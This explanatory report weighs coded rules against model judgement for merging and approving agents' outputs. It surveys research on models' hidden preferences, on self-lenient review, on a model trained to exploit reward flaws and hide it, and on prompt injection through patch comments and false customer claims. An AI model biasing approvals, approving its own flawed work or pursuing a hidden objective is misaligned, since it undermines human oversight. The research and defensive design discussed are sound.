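# Merge and approval decisions in multi-agent AI systems: deterministic code or model judgement

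## What are merge and gating decisions, and who can make them?

In a multi-agent AI system, several language models work on one task, each doing a part of it or attempting the whole. The merge decision is how to combine their outputs into one result once they finish. The gating decision is whether that result may proceed, must go back for more work, or must go to a person. A language model can make both decisions, and so can an ordinary computer program that applies fixed rules to the models' outputs. Engineers currently build systems both ways.

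### Agents and orchestrators

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, the harness, carries out actions the model requests, such as opening a file or running a test, and returns the results so that the model can choose its next step. The programmer Simon Willison, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), wrote that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

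A sub-agent is an agent that does one part of a task for another component. Will Larson, who builds such systems at the credit card company Imprint, explains in *Building internal agents* (2026) that each sub-agent has its own instructions, tools and context window, which is the text the model can process at one time. Several sub-agents can therefore work at once without reading each other's drafts, and something else has to combine the drafts.

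The orchestrator, the component that hands out tasks and collects results, can make these decisions. It is often a language model. In the system that *E³-Orch* (2026) describes, one model splits a question into subtasks, picks an agent for each, combines the results, and decides whether to start another round or finish with an answer. An orchestrator can also be at least partly plain code. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) computes a complexity score between 0 and 10 for each query before any agent starts. The score is a weighted sum of five quantities, including the query's length and the number of separate requirements. If the score is below a threshold, the query goes to a single agent. If it is above, the system splits the work.

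Orchestrators merge agents' outputs in roughly three ways. Selection picks one candidate and discards the rest. Voting counts how many agents agree. Synthesis writes a new output that blends the candidates. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends a form of synthesis in which a "manager" agent calls specialists as tools and composes the final answer itself. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of how researchers train orchestrators, treats aggregation as a separate decision. In both trained aggregation methods it discusses, a model summarises the sub-agents' reports. The survey calls such summaries "lossy and uncalibrated", meaning that they leave out details and don't reliably show how certain each report was.

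### Pull requests, required checks and protected branches

Most of the evidence on gating comes from software development, where teams had to solve a version of this problem for human programmers. A team keeps its code in a shared repository. The main branch is the version that everyone builds on, and other branches hold work in progress. A pull request "proposes merging code changes from one branch into another", as the code-hosting service GitHub puts it in *About pull requests*. Meta calls a pull request a diff. Reviewers comment on the proposed changes, automated tests run against them, and the author revises.

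A status check is the result that an outside process, typically a test run, reports for each new version of the code, as GitHub's *About status checks* explains. The repository's administrators can make a check required, which blocks a pull request from entering the branch until the check comes back successful, skipped or neutral. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists other conditions they can set on an important branch, including a minimum number of approving reviews and a list of who may push changes. GitHub can merge a pull request automatically once it meets every condition. On busy branches, it can also queue approved pull requests and rerun the checks on each one together with those ahead of it, since two changes that work separately may fail when combined.

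Branch protection is a gate in deterministic code. By default, its rules do not apply to people with administrator permissions.

In this report, a merge decision determines how rival or partial outputs from several agents become the one result that goes forward. Programmers use "merge" for a later step. When they "merge a pull request", they let a finished change into the main branch, which is the outcome of a gating decision.

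### Three patches for a payment bug

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice for one order. An orchestrator sends the bug report to three coding agents, and each writes a patch, a set of changes to the shop's code. Patch A adds a dozen lines that block a second charge with the same order number. Patch B rewrites about two hundred lines that handle retries of failed payments. Patch C changes three lines so that the receipt lists only one charge, but the bank still receives two. The shop's existing tests check only the receipt, and all three patches pass them.

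The merge decision is which patch becomes the pull request. A synthesis would combine parts of the others into a fourth patch, which would need its own tests. The gating decision is whether the pull request may enter the main branch, which the shop's checkout runs from. There are four main ways to assign these decisions.

Code can decide from facts alone. A program runs the tests on all three patches, discards any that fail, and keeps the remaining patch that changes the fewest lines. It admits that patch if the required checks succeed and the change is under fifty lines. Otherwise it escalates, meaning it sends the decision to a person. Another program could measure every input again. The models that wrote the patches have no part in these decisions.

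Code can also decide with a model's rating as one input. For example, a model might read each patch and rate how risky it looks from 0 to 100. The program then picks the patch with the lowest score and accepts it if the tests pass and the score is below 20, a threshold set by whoever wrote the rule. Meta's RADAR, described in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), uses risk scores alongside several other coded and model-run checks.

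In the third arrangement, a model decides and code can veto. The model picks a patch and approves it, but the branch rules still block the patch if a check fails. The code cannot approve a patch that the model rejects. GitHub made this arrangement possible in September 2026. Its assistant Copilot already reviewed pull requests, and GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that each review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready. That assessment alone doesn't affect whether the pull request can merge, but administrators can choose to count Copilot's approval toward the required number for file paths they select. The approval lapses when someone adds new code. If a repository requires only one approval, Copilot's can be enough, but if it requires two, a second reviewer still has to agree. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* works from a similar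 policy file.

Finally, a model can make the decision with no further check. The orchestrator reads the patches, picks one and merges it into the main branch with its own credentials. This can happen without anyone designing it, because if a branch has no protection rules, anyone with write access, including an agent, can merge at any time.

A system can combine model judgement with deterministic code. Since version 2.2, the code editor Cursor can run several agents on the same problem. When all have finished, a model picks the best solution and adds a comment explaining the choice. This is a merge decision by model judgement, though Cursor presents it as a recommendation. The chosen patch may then have to pass a gate made entirely of code.

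### Proposing, deciding and executing

Code always performs the final step, even when a model makes the decision. A model emits text, and as Willison notes, it can only request actions, which the harness then executes. If the harness executes every request it receives, the model has made the decision. A request counts as a proposal only when it has no effect until something else accepts it.

So for any such system we need to ask separately who proposes a change, who decides whether to accept it and who executes it. In the payment example, the coding agents propose patches and GitHub's servers execute the change to the main branch. The four arrangements differ in who or what decides whether a patch is merged.

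In Conductor, an open-source tool from Microsoft, a model can make the gating decision even though the routing is deterministic. Users specify in a text file which agents run, in what order, and under what conditions work passes from one to the next. The tool follows the first condition that matches, and no model takes part in the routing. Microsoft's post *Conductor* includes a sample workflow in which one agent writes a design document and a second reviews it, returning a numerical score and a yes-or-no field named "approved". If the field is yes, the workflow ends; if not, the document goes back to the first agent. The reviewer model therefore makes the gating decision, because the workflow checks nothing else about the document before ending. The routing rule ignores the score, but changing one line of the file to compare it with a threshold would make code decide based on the model's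 rating.

The same tool supports stricter designs. A workflow can run a test suite between the step that writes code and the step that reviews it, and branch on whether the tests succeeded. It can also pause and ask a person to decide.

Microsoft acknowledges that a model works well as an orchestrator when the task is exploratory and the plan must change along the way. It argues for fixed routing when people know the structure of the work in advance, as in review loops, because a planning model then adds cost, delay and unpredictability. This comes from a vendor's launch post that gives no measurements, but its distinction matches what Larson found in practice.

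GitHub's rules also separate the proposer from the decider, even when the proposer is a machine. They in effect treat a person who asks Copilot to write a pull request as one of its authors. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, that person's approval does not count toward the required number, and someone else has to approve.

### Larson's move from prompts to scripts

At Imprint, colleagues posted pull requests in a chat channel to ask for reviews, but often nobody marked the message after the code was merged. Larson assigned this task to an agent. *Building an internal agent* (Larson, 2026) describes its instructions, which were to read the last ten messages, extract each pull request link, check its status on GitHub, and add a "merged" symbol if the request was merged or closed. This usually worked, but the agent sometimes marked pull requests that were still open, and then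 no one reviewed them. Although the errors were few and small, they made the symbol too unreliable to be useful.

Each workflow in Imprint's system now has a setting that selects either a model or a script as its coordinator. A script can use the same tools as the model, and it can call a sub-agent for one narrow judgement and then resume control. Engineers review the scripts like any other software. New workflows still start with a model as coordinator, and Larson's team replaces it with a script if it proves too slow or unreliable. The team uses a model to write the script from the old prompt, and the script nearly always works on the first attempt.

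*Agents as scaffolding for recurring tasks* describes a later case that is closer to a gate. Larson wanted an agent to pass on only critical security alerts, but it kept letting through high-severity and occasionally medium-severity ones, despite repeated instructions in capital letters. Now a script reads the severity field and drops alerts that aren't critical. One agent then works out which team owns the affected code, and a second writes the message. Larson reports that this version "works 100% of the time".

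These are one engineer's recollections, and they include no error rates for the versions that failed. They also concern questions a program can answer by reading a stored field, since GitHub records whether a pull request is merged and each alert includes its severity. Finding the right owner for a piece of code requires weighing ownership files against recent activity, and Larson left that to the model.

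### What "deterministic" promises

Deterministic code returns the same decision whenever it receives the same recorded inputs, but model-run workflows often do not. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026), which compares the two approaches for translating old business software, points to earlier findings that small variations in a model's output can change the course of an entire run.

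The word "recorded" matters in that definition because the inputs can change while the patch and the rule stay the same. A test that depends on a network connection may pass once and fail an hour later, and the gate will then give two different decisions on the same patch. A model asked twice to rate patch B may answer 15 and then 25, on opposite sides of the threshold. Reproducing a decision therefore requires the test result or rating that the program actually received.

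A deterministic decision can still be hard to predict. GitHub applies only one branch protection rule to a branch at a time, and it warns that it can be difficult to know which rule will apply when several match the same branch.

Using deterministic code does not make a decision correct. One of the five quantities in the complexity score of Srivastava and colleagues is reasoning depth, which the program scores from indicator words, giving 3 points for "list" and 9 for "design". Because reasoning depth has a weight of 0.2, swapping one word for the other always changes the total by 1.2 points out of 10, however easy the question is. In the payment example, the program that decides from facts alone selects the patch that passes the tests with the fewest changed lines. This is patch C, which hides the second charge without removing it. The program will admit C on every run until someone adds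 a test that counts the charges at the bank, after which it will reject C on every run.

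## How does a model that merges or approves come to have hidden preferences?

When a coded rule selects patch C because it changes the fewest lines, anyone can look up that reason. A model's reason for selecting a patch may not be in its instructions. Suppose an engineer tells the orchestrator to pick "the best patch" for the double charge, and patches A and B both fix it. The model may tend to pick whichever patch comes first in the prompt, has the longer explanation, or was written by a model from its own family. The system is then following a selection policy that nobody chose. A hidden preference is a systematic tendency of this kind, which favours some outputs on grounds that no instruction or policy states.

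### Changes that should make no difference

An engineer can test for a hidden preference by changing something irrelevant and checking whether the decision changes. For example, they can reverse the order of patches A and B, swap the names of the agents that wrote them, or reword a patch's explanation without changing its code. The model should choose the same code each time. If its choice tends to follow the position, name or wording over many trials, and its policy doesn't call for using them, it has a hidden preference.

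Voting theory has a similar idea. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority rule is the only way to decide between two options that meets four conditions. It always returns a result, which may be a tie. It is anonymous, meaning the result depends on how many people voted for each option and not on who they were. It is neutral, meaning that if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too. It is positively responsive, meaning that if an option is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards it, that option wins.

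In a merge by voting, the sub-agents are the voters and their answers are the options. Swapping the agents' names tests anonymity, and reordering the answers tests neutrality, because "the first answer" is only a label. May's theorem has no condition that corresponds to rewording an answer, because votes have no wording to change. A program that counts votes can satisfy anonymity and neutrality by construction, although a tie-break such as "take the answer that arrived first" violates neutrality. If a model reads the candidates instead, someone has to measure whether it meets these conditions.

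A team can also break these conditions on purpose. It might give a security specialist's vote double weight, which violates anonymity, but the preference isn't hidden if the team states it in the policy.

A hidden preference is only one reason a model might put patch B ahead of patch A. Random noise in its answers reduces accuracy but favours no kind of patch in the long run. A stated criterion, such as "prefer the smaller change", consistently favours one kind of patch, but people can see it and object. An unstated preference is just as consistent but shows up only in the statistics. A model might also pursue a goal, choosing patches for their effects, such as leaving a security hole in the checkout, and it might behave differently when it expected a test.

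Nearly all the measurements concern unstated biases, and much of the difficulty is telling them apart from noise. Swap tests, which change a candidate's position, name or wording, also miss some biases. A model that always favours patches that add a new software library will pass every swap test, because the library stays in the code. Finding that kind of bias requires pairs of candidates already known to be equally good, or independent knowledge of which candidate is right.

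### How training fills the gaps in an instruction

An instruction to pick the "best" patch doesn't specify how to weigh a small change against a thorough one, or what to assume when a patch comes without an explanation. The model still has to choose, and associations left over from training can determine its choice.

The most detailed evidence of hidden preferences comes from shopping rather than programming. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers in response to 4,822 requests. The task resembles a merge by selection because the agent picks from up to ten candidates, given a list of requirements. A separate model recorded which requirements each result met, without seeing where the result came from. The researchers then compared results from different websites that met the same requirements,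 and rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position.

All 12 models preferred some websites and avoided others in each of the three domains, and they largely agreed on which. All of them preferred Walmart, and ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia, a competing hotel site. These preferences could override the user's request. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of results in which one met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected exactly one. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the median rate of choosing the worse result was 68%. The median was 2% when the sites were reversed, and 19% when the agent had no clear preference about either site.

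Walmart's listings might be better in ways the requirements don't cover, so the researchers kept the titles and text of both results fixed and swapped only the displayed sources. Every model in every domain chose the same content more often when it was shown with the preferred source. In shopping, the difference ranged from 19 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano to 65 for Llama 4 Maverick. The difference was smaller for hotels, and for some models it was too small to distinguish from chance.

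The agents' explanations suggested how this happens. When a request set a price limit and a listing had no price, agents sometimes justified choosing a preferred retailer by saying it usually has low prices. Such explanations may not be reliable. To test whether the missing price mattered, Song and colleagues added the same acceptable price to both listings. The preferred retailer's share of choices fell in all five models they tested, but by very different amounts. It fell from 88% to 59% for Tulu 3 8B, but only from 96% to 94% for Qwen3.5-27B. Missing information seems to explain a good part of the preference in some models and very little in others.

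The researchers also tried correcting the assumption through the prompt. Telling the models that the source had no relation to the price changed the share by at most 1.3 points in either direction. Telling them that the avoided retailer was usually cheap reduced it by 7 to 23 points. This suggests that telling a merging model to ignore irrelevant features may not fix it. The instruction that worked replaced one assumption with another, and to write it, the engineer had to know which retailer the model was avoiding.

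Training can create a preference like this without anyone rewarding it. In another experiment, Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose whichever of two products better met a request, and labelled the products with invented retailers such as "Kelto" and "Varnis". The reward depended only on meeting the request, but the better product carried the Kelto label in 80% of the training pairs. When the trained models then saw pairs of equally good products, they chose the retailer in Kelto's role 70% to 75% of the time, averaged over three pairs of invented names. That share was about half when the better product had carried each label equally often in training, and about a quarter when it had carried the Kelto label in only 20% of pairs.

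A model that learns from human ratings of code could pick up similar shortcuts. If patches with long explanations were better on average in its training data, it could learn to favour them even when the code is no better. This example is conjecture, but the invented retailers show that the mechanism works.

### Order, style and majority pressure

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) studied merging directly in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*. Four small open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, attempted 220 competition mathematics problems three times each. The researchers put the models into groups of three. When the members of a group disagreed, they also acted as judges and chose among the answers. Because the correct answers are known, any effect of how the answers were presented shows up as a change in accuracy.

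The first test was of style. Each judge saw one worked solution for each distinct answer, so it could not tell which answer was most popular. Another model call then rewrote all the solutions in the same plain prose, with instructions to keep the reasoning, the numbers and the length. Across 12 combinations of judge and group, rewriting raised accuracy in eight, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in three. The largest gain was 5.7 percentage points and the largest loss was 2.8. On balance, then, the original styles made the judges less accurate, though some of the smaller changes may be noise.

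Next, Lee and colleagues asked each judge to choose a second time, under four conditions:

| What the judge saw the second time | Wrong choices that changed | Right choices that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The same candidates in the same order | 44.2% | 11.7% |
| The candidates in reverse order | 48.3% | 14.0% |
| The strongest rival answer twice, as an exact copy | 56.2% | 18.9% |
| The strongest rival answer twice, with two different solutions | 59.8% | 19.1% |

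These judges change 44.2% of their wrong choices even when nothing has changed (top row), so most of the 59.8% they change when in a minority (bottom row) is noise. Reversing the order adds about four points for wrong choices and two for right ones. Including an exact copy of a rival solution, which contains no new evidence, adds a further 12 and 7 points. Majority pressure is therefore real in these models and larger than the effect of order, but much smaller than the 59.8% alone would suggest.

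Lee and colleagues found that a judge's choice is more likely to be right if the judge keeps it under majority pressure. On problems where the judges disagreed, 30.3% of their first choices were correct, compared with 46.9% of the choices they kept under pressure. The researchers built this into a merging procedure in which the models vote and a fixed rule counts the votes. The rule accepts an answer if at least one judge kept it under pressure and more than half of the judges support it in the second round. Otherwise it falls back on the judges' first choices, and then on the combined votes.

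Across the four groups, this procedure was 3.2 to 6.2 points more accurate than the best competing method that needed no hindsight, partly because plain majority voting left room for improvement. On average, at least one attempt was correct on 83.6% of problems, but voting found the correct answer on only 72.2%. The method suits mathematics well because it is easy to tell whether two answers match. Three patches for a payment bug will rarely be identical, so it is less clear what would count as a majority.

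Majority pressure can also accumulate. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave populations of agents the titles of 48 newly generated songs. Each agent picked four songs, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some populations, agents could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song. For all 13 models tested, the favourites in these populations differed from those of agents that had chosen independently. In 12 of the 13 models, when the counts were visible, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. This held for all 13 when the songs were also listed in order of popularity.

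More capable models herded less. GPT-5 departed from its independent choices about as much as people did in a well-known earlier experiment with real music, although the two set-ups differ too much for a close comparison. No song is the correct recommendation, so the study measures divergence from independent choices, not error. Still, an orchestrator creates similar conditions whenever it shows the third reviewer that the first two approved.

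### Preference for its own output

Several studies report that models acting as judges favour text they wrote themselves, but much of the reported effect is noise. Such a bias would matter a great deal for an orchestrator that chooses between its own draft and another model's.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared how often a judge preferred its own answer with how often three strong outside models preferred that same answer. The gap was 21.6 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.4 for the 70-billion-parameter version. It was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. Chen and colleagues recommended using larger models as judges. Style again contributed to the gap. When another model rewrote both answers in one "attractive" style, the gap for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

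This measure can overstate a weak model's bias towards itself. If the model cannot tell its own poor answer from a good one, it will guess and pick its own about half the time. The outside judges will almost never pick that answer, so the guessing looks like a strong bias.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They took the questions on which a judge's own answer was the worse one, replaced that answer with an equally unsuccessful answer from a different model, and asked the judge again. Only the difference between the two rates counts as self-preference:

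excess = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

They applied this control to data from four earlier experiments, including Chen and colleagues', for a total of 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, it explained 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

The control also changes which models look biased. On one of Chen and colleagues' sets of everyday requests, Qwen2.5-0.5B picked its own answer in 49.8% of the cases where that answer was worse, but it picked other models' worse answers just as often, so its excess was about zero. The excess was 9.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter version and 11.9 for the 32-billion one. The smallest model was guessing, while the larger two moderately preferred their own answers. This need not contradict the finding that larger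 models do better overall. A stronger model gives the worse answer less often, so it has fewer chances to show this bias, and the bias has less effect on an average over all questions.

The excess that remains after the control varies by model and task. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Roytburg and colleagues found an excess of 19.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. On short programming tasks, the excess was about 10 points for Qwen and 9 for Llama, and several other models had no measurable excess. Letting the judge reason step by step before voting did not reliably help.

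Most of those models date from 2024. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) used four newer models to judge how well agents handled customer complaints. After adjusting for how each judge used the rating scale, it found that every judge gave its own model family the largest advantage. The effect was strongest in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, somewhat weaker in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and much smaller in GPT-5.

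Researchers have not settled what the judges respond to. One theory is that models rate predictable text highly, and a model finds its own text predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing outputs that were equally predictable to the judge. Its measure of self-preference, which equals 1 when there is none, was still 1.48 on programming tasks among the most predictable outputs, though only 1.03 on health questions. It was also higher for long outputs, and it reached 1.88 for programs that the judge recognised as its own. Predictability therefore doesn't fully explain self-preference, at least for code.

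### Leniency towards its own actions

A gating decision usually concerns one patch rather than a choice between several, so the relevant question is whether a model approves its own work too easily. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, keeping the patch or action the same and changing where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, a user presented it in a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the other conditions, the model had just produced it and rated it either in the same reply or in answer to a follow-up question. Many coding tools use a follow-up question when a developer asks an agent to review what it has just written.

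The models were more lenient when they reviewed their work in the same conversation where they had done it. Some patches contained security holes because the researchers had planted comments in the code with requests for unsafe changes. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the patch was presented as its own earlier output.

The leniency also made ratings less informative, since it mostly raised the scores of bad patches. When one patch that passed its tests and one that failed were picked at random, the passing patch had the higher baseline rating 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model rated its own patch in the same reply, and to 92% when it did so in response to a follow-up question. Allowing more reasoning did not consistently improve the ratings.

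Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect. Ratings under different authorship statements usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The bias arose when the patch appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier turn. A team can therefore easily avoid it by copying the patch into a new conversation and asking for the rating there. Khullar and colleagues also warn that ordinary testing can miss the problem. In the programming task, ratings in the lenient format were 99% accurate by the same measure when a different model had written the patches. A team that tests its reviewer on a fixed collection of code written by others would conclude that the reviewer works well, and then deploy it to review code it wrote itself.

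These conversations were short and artificial, and the size of the effect in a long agent session is unknown. Still, it is fairly clear that in the online shop, an orchestrator that writes patch B should not approve it in the same conversation.

Strong models also do well on tests that change only the author's name. Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which Claude models graded the safety of an agent's behaviour. They were told that either Claude or another company's model had produced it, but the same weaker model had produced all of it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, graded transcripts measurably more leniently when they were attributed to Claude, especially when the prompt included a reminder that it was Claude itself. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For an earlier version of Mythos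 Preview, it was under 0.1, which was not distinguishable from zero.

*The Quiet Bundling*, an account of experiments with coding agents, reports a similar result. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex graded 25 pieces of Python code under randomly assigned author labels, and neither gave meaningfully better grades to code labelled as its own company's. However, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels can bias judges in both directions.

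### The same policy with a different tilt

*The Quiet Bundling* did find a strong preference when it asked the two agents to design evaluation systems for 30 situations, such as certifying an election or arbitrating a contract, and to appoint a model to the position of authority. When free to name any model, both agents almost always appointed their own. When the prompt recommended a competitor, Codex generally accepted it, but Claude Code still appointed Claude 92% of the time.

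The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, appointed itself only 7% of the time when the researchers called it directly rather than through Claude Code. They suspect that the instructions bundled with Claude Code cause the difference, but they found direct evidence only in a related experiment about which company's software library to use. If they are right, an update to the program that runs a model can change its preferences even when the model and the customer's policy stay the same.

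Changing the model can also change the preference. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, GPT-5.4-nano was 6 points less likely to select a result from Amazon than an equivalent one from an average site, while GPT-5.6-Luna was 16 points more likely. Both are OpenAI models, but they differ in more than age, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a newer version. Still, a company that switched from one to the other would reverse the preference without changing its instructions. Newer models are not necessarily more neutral. Within the Qwen and Llama families, the newer models had stronger source preferences.

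A coded rule can be just as biased as a model, but its bias changes only when someone changes the rule or its inputs. A test result for a model applies to one combination of model, harness and prompt, so the team has to repeat the test whenever any of them changes.

### How small tilts add up, and how hard they are to see

Suppose a system generates many candidate patches and chooses which one to merge by knockout. A model compares the patches in pairs, and the winners advance until one is left. Half the patches have long explanations and half have short ones, but they are otherwise equally good. When a pair has one of each, the model picks the patch with the long explanation with probability q = 0.55.

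Let p be the share of long candidates at the start of a round. With random pairing, both candidates are long with probability p², in which case the winner is certainly long. The pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p), and then the winner is long with probability q. So the share after the round is

p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)q

The share of long candidates starts at 50% and rises to 52.5% after one round, 55.0% after two and 57.5% after three. Three rounds are enough to reduce eight candidates to one. Reducing sixteen candidates to one takes a fourth round, which raises the share to 59.9%. If the model were only noisy, with q = 0.5, the share would stay at 50% after any number of rounds.

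Even a slight preference between candidates that look equally good can do harm, because they may differ in ways no one thought to check. For example, a model that favors long explanations may end up choosing larger patches that are harder to maintain, and the effect repeats with every merge.

Small tilts are also hard to detect. Suppose a team wants to know whether a model favours one type in equal pairs, and accepts the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the test's power). If the true split is q to 1 − q, the number of independent comparisons it needs is roughly

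n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q)))² / (q − 0.5)²

This gives about 190 comparisons for a 60:40 split, about 780 for 55:45 and about 4,900 for 52:48. A team making 20 such comparisons a day would need around eight months to collect the 4,900, and the model might well change in the meantime.

The team can test faster offline by replaying stored pairs of patches with the order or the names swapped. This takes many different pairs, because repeating one pair a hundred times mostly measures the model's preference between those two patches. The team would also have to guess which features to test, since no complete list exists.

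Using several models as judges helps with some hidden preferences but not others. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six older models from OpenAI and Anthropic rank one another's anonymous answers. The models' rankings of themselves matched human opinion poorly. Combining all the rankings with a voting rule that minimises total disagreement did better. On a general set of questions, the combined ranking had an average correlation of 0.37 with human rankings, compared with 0.31 for the best single judge. This makes sense if each model favours itself, because the models' preferences then differ and partly cancel out.

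Voting cannot cancel a preference that all the judges share. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *CARE* that model judges often make the same mistakes because they share training data and respond alike to length and style, so a majority vote can preserve or even amplify an error. Their method estimates these shared influences statistically and separates them from quality, which reduced errors by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. The method must either assume that the judges agree most strongly on quality or use some human ratings to identify it. Shared preferences could also affect votes between websites, where Song and colleagues found that models have preferences, because a panel of models that all prefer Walmart will vote for it.

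### Hidden objectives

None of these measurements shows a model pursuing an aim of its own. The models that learned to favour "Kelto" had no stake in the invented shop, and ordinary training on correlated data was enough to produce the preference. Khullar and colleagues found leniency resembling what one would expect if copies of a model were colluding to approve each other's work, but they found it in models that are very unlikely to be scheming. They conclude that such failures may not be decisive evidence of scheming, and that they can still occur when scheming has been ruled out.

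Researchers study deliberately pursued objectives by planting one in a model and seeing whether others can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the automated scoring that shapes models during training, and to avoid revealing that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. *AuditBench* (2026) extends this approach into a benchmark that tests auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours.

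The audits show that a model can have a hidden objective and that investigators with enough access can sometimes discover it. They don't show how common such objectives are in models that companies actually use, because the researchers planted them in the models being audited. Swap tests would help little in finding one. A model with a hidden objective to preserve a particular security hole could approve the patch that keeps it regardless of the order, the author's name or the wording, and so appear neutral. A company that rents its merging model from a vendor usually has the same access as the team that failed to find the hidden objective.

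## What are the arguments for letting code decide?

Hidden preferences are one reason to take merge and gating decisions away from a model, but the engineers who argue for code mostly give other reasons. Five arguments come up repeatedly. Some support letting code decide, while others support only letting code run the process around the decision.

### Exact execution

Some steps in a workflow are correct only if they run exactly as written. If three agents submit patches, for example, the orchestrator must test all three. In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put loops, branches and sequencing in this class, unlike summarising or making a judgement call, where nobody can specify the right output in advance. They add that a model samples every output from a probability distribution, including the outputs that decide what happens next. A program that loops over eight web pages will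 fetch each page once, but a model running the same loop may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. They conclude that a program should control the workflow and call a model only where a step needs reasoning.

Small error rates add up over a long run. If a model makes each control decision correctly with probability p, and errors are independent and never repaired, then all n decisions are correct with probability pⁿ. For 100 decisions, that probability is 37% when p = 0.99, 90% when p = 0.999 and 99% when p = 0.9999.

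The same figures suggest that a good enough model makes the problem negligible. Models also repair some of their mistakes, which the formula ignores. Qi and colleagues reply that a stronger model lowers the error rate but never provides a guarantee. That is true, but it matters little in a short run where errors do little harm. The more practical reply is that a loop takes almost no effort to write, so there is little reason to accept even a small risk. Like Microsoft, Qi and colleagues limit their claim to workflows whose structure people know in advance.

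Their evidence is a computer-use agent built this way. It succeeded on 86.8% of tasks in three domains of OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, with up to 15 steps per task. Its model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 72.1% on its own with up to 100 steps. The 72.1% figure comes from a public leaderboard, and the two set-ups differ in more than what controls the loop, so the gap can't all be credited to the code.

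Choosing between patches A and B is a judgement call under Qi and colleagues' classification. Their argument therefore supports using code to ensure every patch is tested before anything merges, but doesn't show that code should pick the winner. They do apply the argument to one kind of merge, in an example where one sub-agent reviews each changed file and a program removes duplicate findings, sorts the rest by severity and decides which to report. This requires findings that a program can compare, which open-ended work often doesn't produce.

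### Reproducing and testing a decision

A coded decision depends only on its recorded inputs. An engineer who finds a bad decision can therefore rerun it, write a failing test, and change the rule until the test passes. The test then catches the same mistake in later versions. A model's decision is much harder to fix this way because it can depend on phrasing, the rest of the context window, and chance.

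However, a decision can be repeatable and still wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) studied 2,160 conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline and retail customers under a written policy. A model judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice, but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. In 11 conversations, human annotators confirmed that the agent had changed the database when the policy forbade it. The judge passed at least ten of these, and a stronger judge passed six. A simple coded check caught all 11, but it determined whether a change was due from the benchmark's answer data, which a real service would not have.

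Coded rules can also be consistently wrong. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote coded gates that checked an airline agent's actions before they took effect. A gate for baggage changes blocked 42 actions, 40 of which were part of the correct solution.

Reddy and colleagues found that fault by comparing each gate's blocks with the correct solutions. They also found that the cancellation gate was right all 161 times it blocked something. Reproducibility makes a bad rule easier to find and replace. A team could remove the baggage gate without changing the cancellation gate, whereas rewording one instruction in a long prompt may change how the model follows the others.

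### Text that tries to persuade

A model that judges a patch receives the patch and its own instructions as text, so anyone who can write a comment in the patch can try to influence the verdict by giving new instructions (a prompt injection) or making false claims. If a program decides by looking up the test result and counting the changed lines, the wording of the comment doesn't affect the result.

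In one of the airline tasks, a customer gives false details to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with coded gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them succeeded in at most one of 16. The gate looked up the booking in the database, so the customer's story had no effect on it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 14 policy layers in production use and found that five lacked this protection and relied on the model to obey its prompt.

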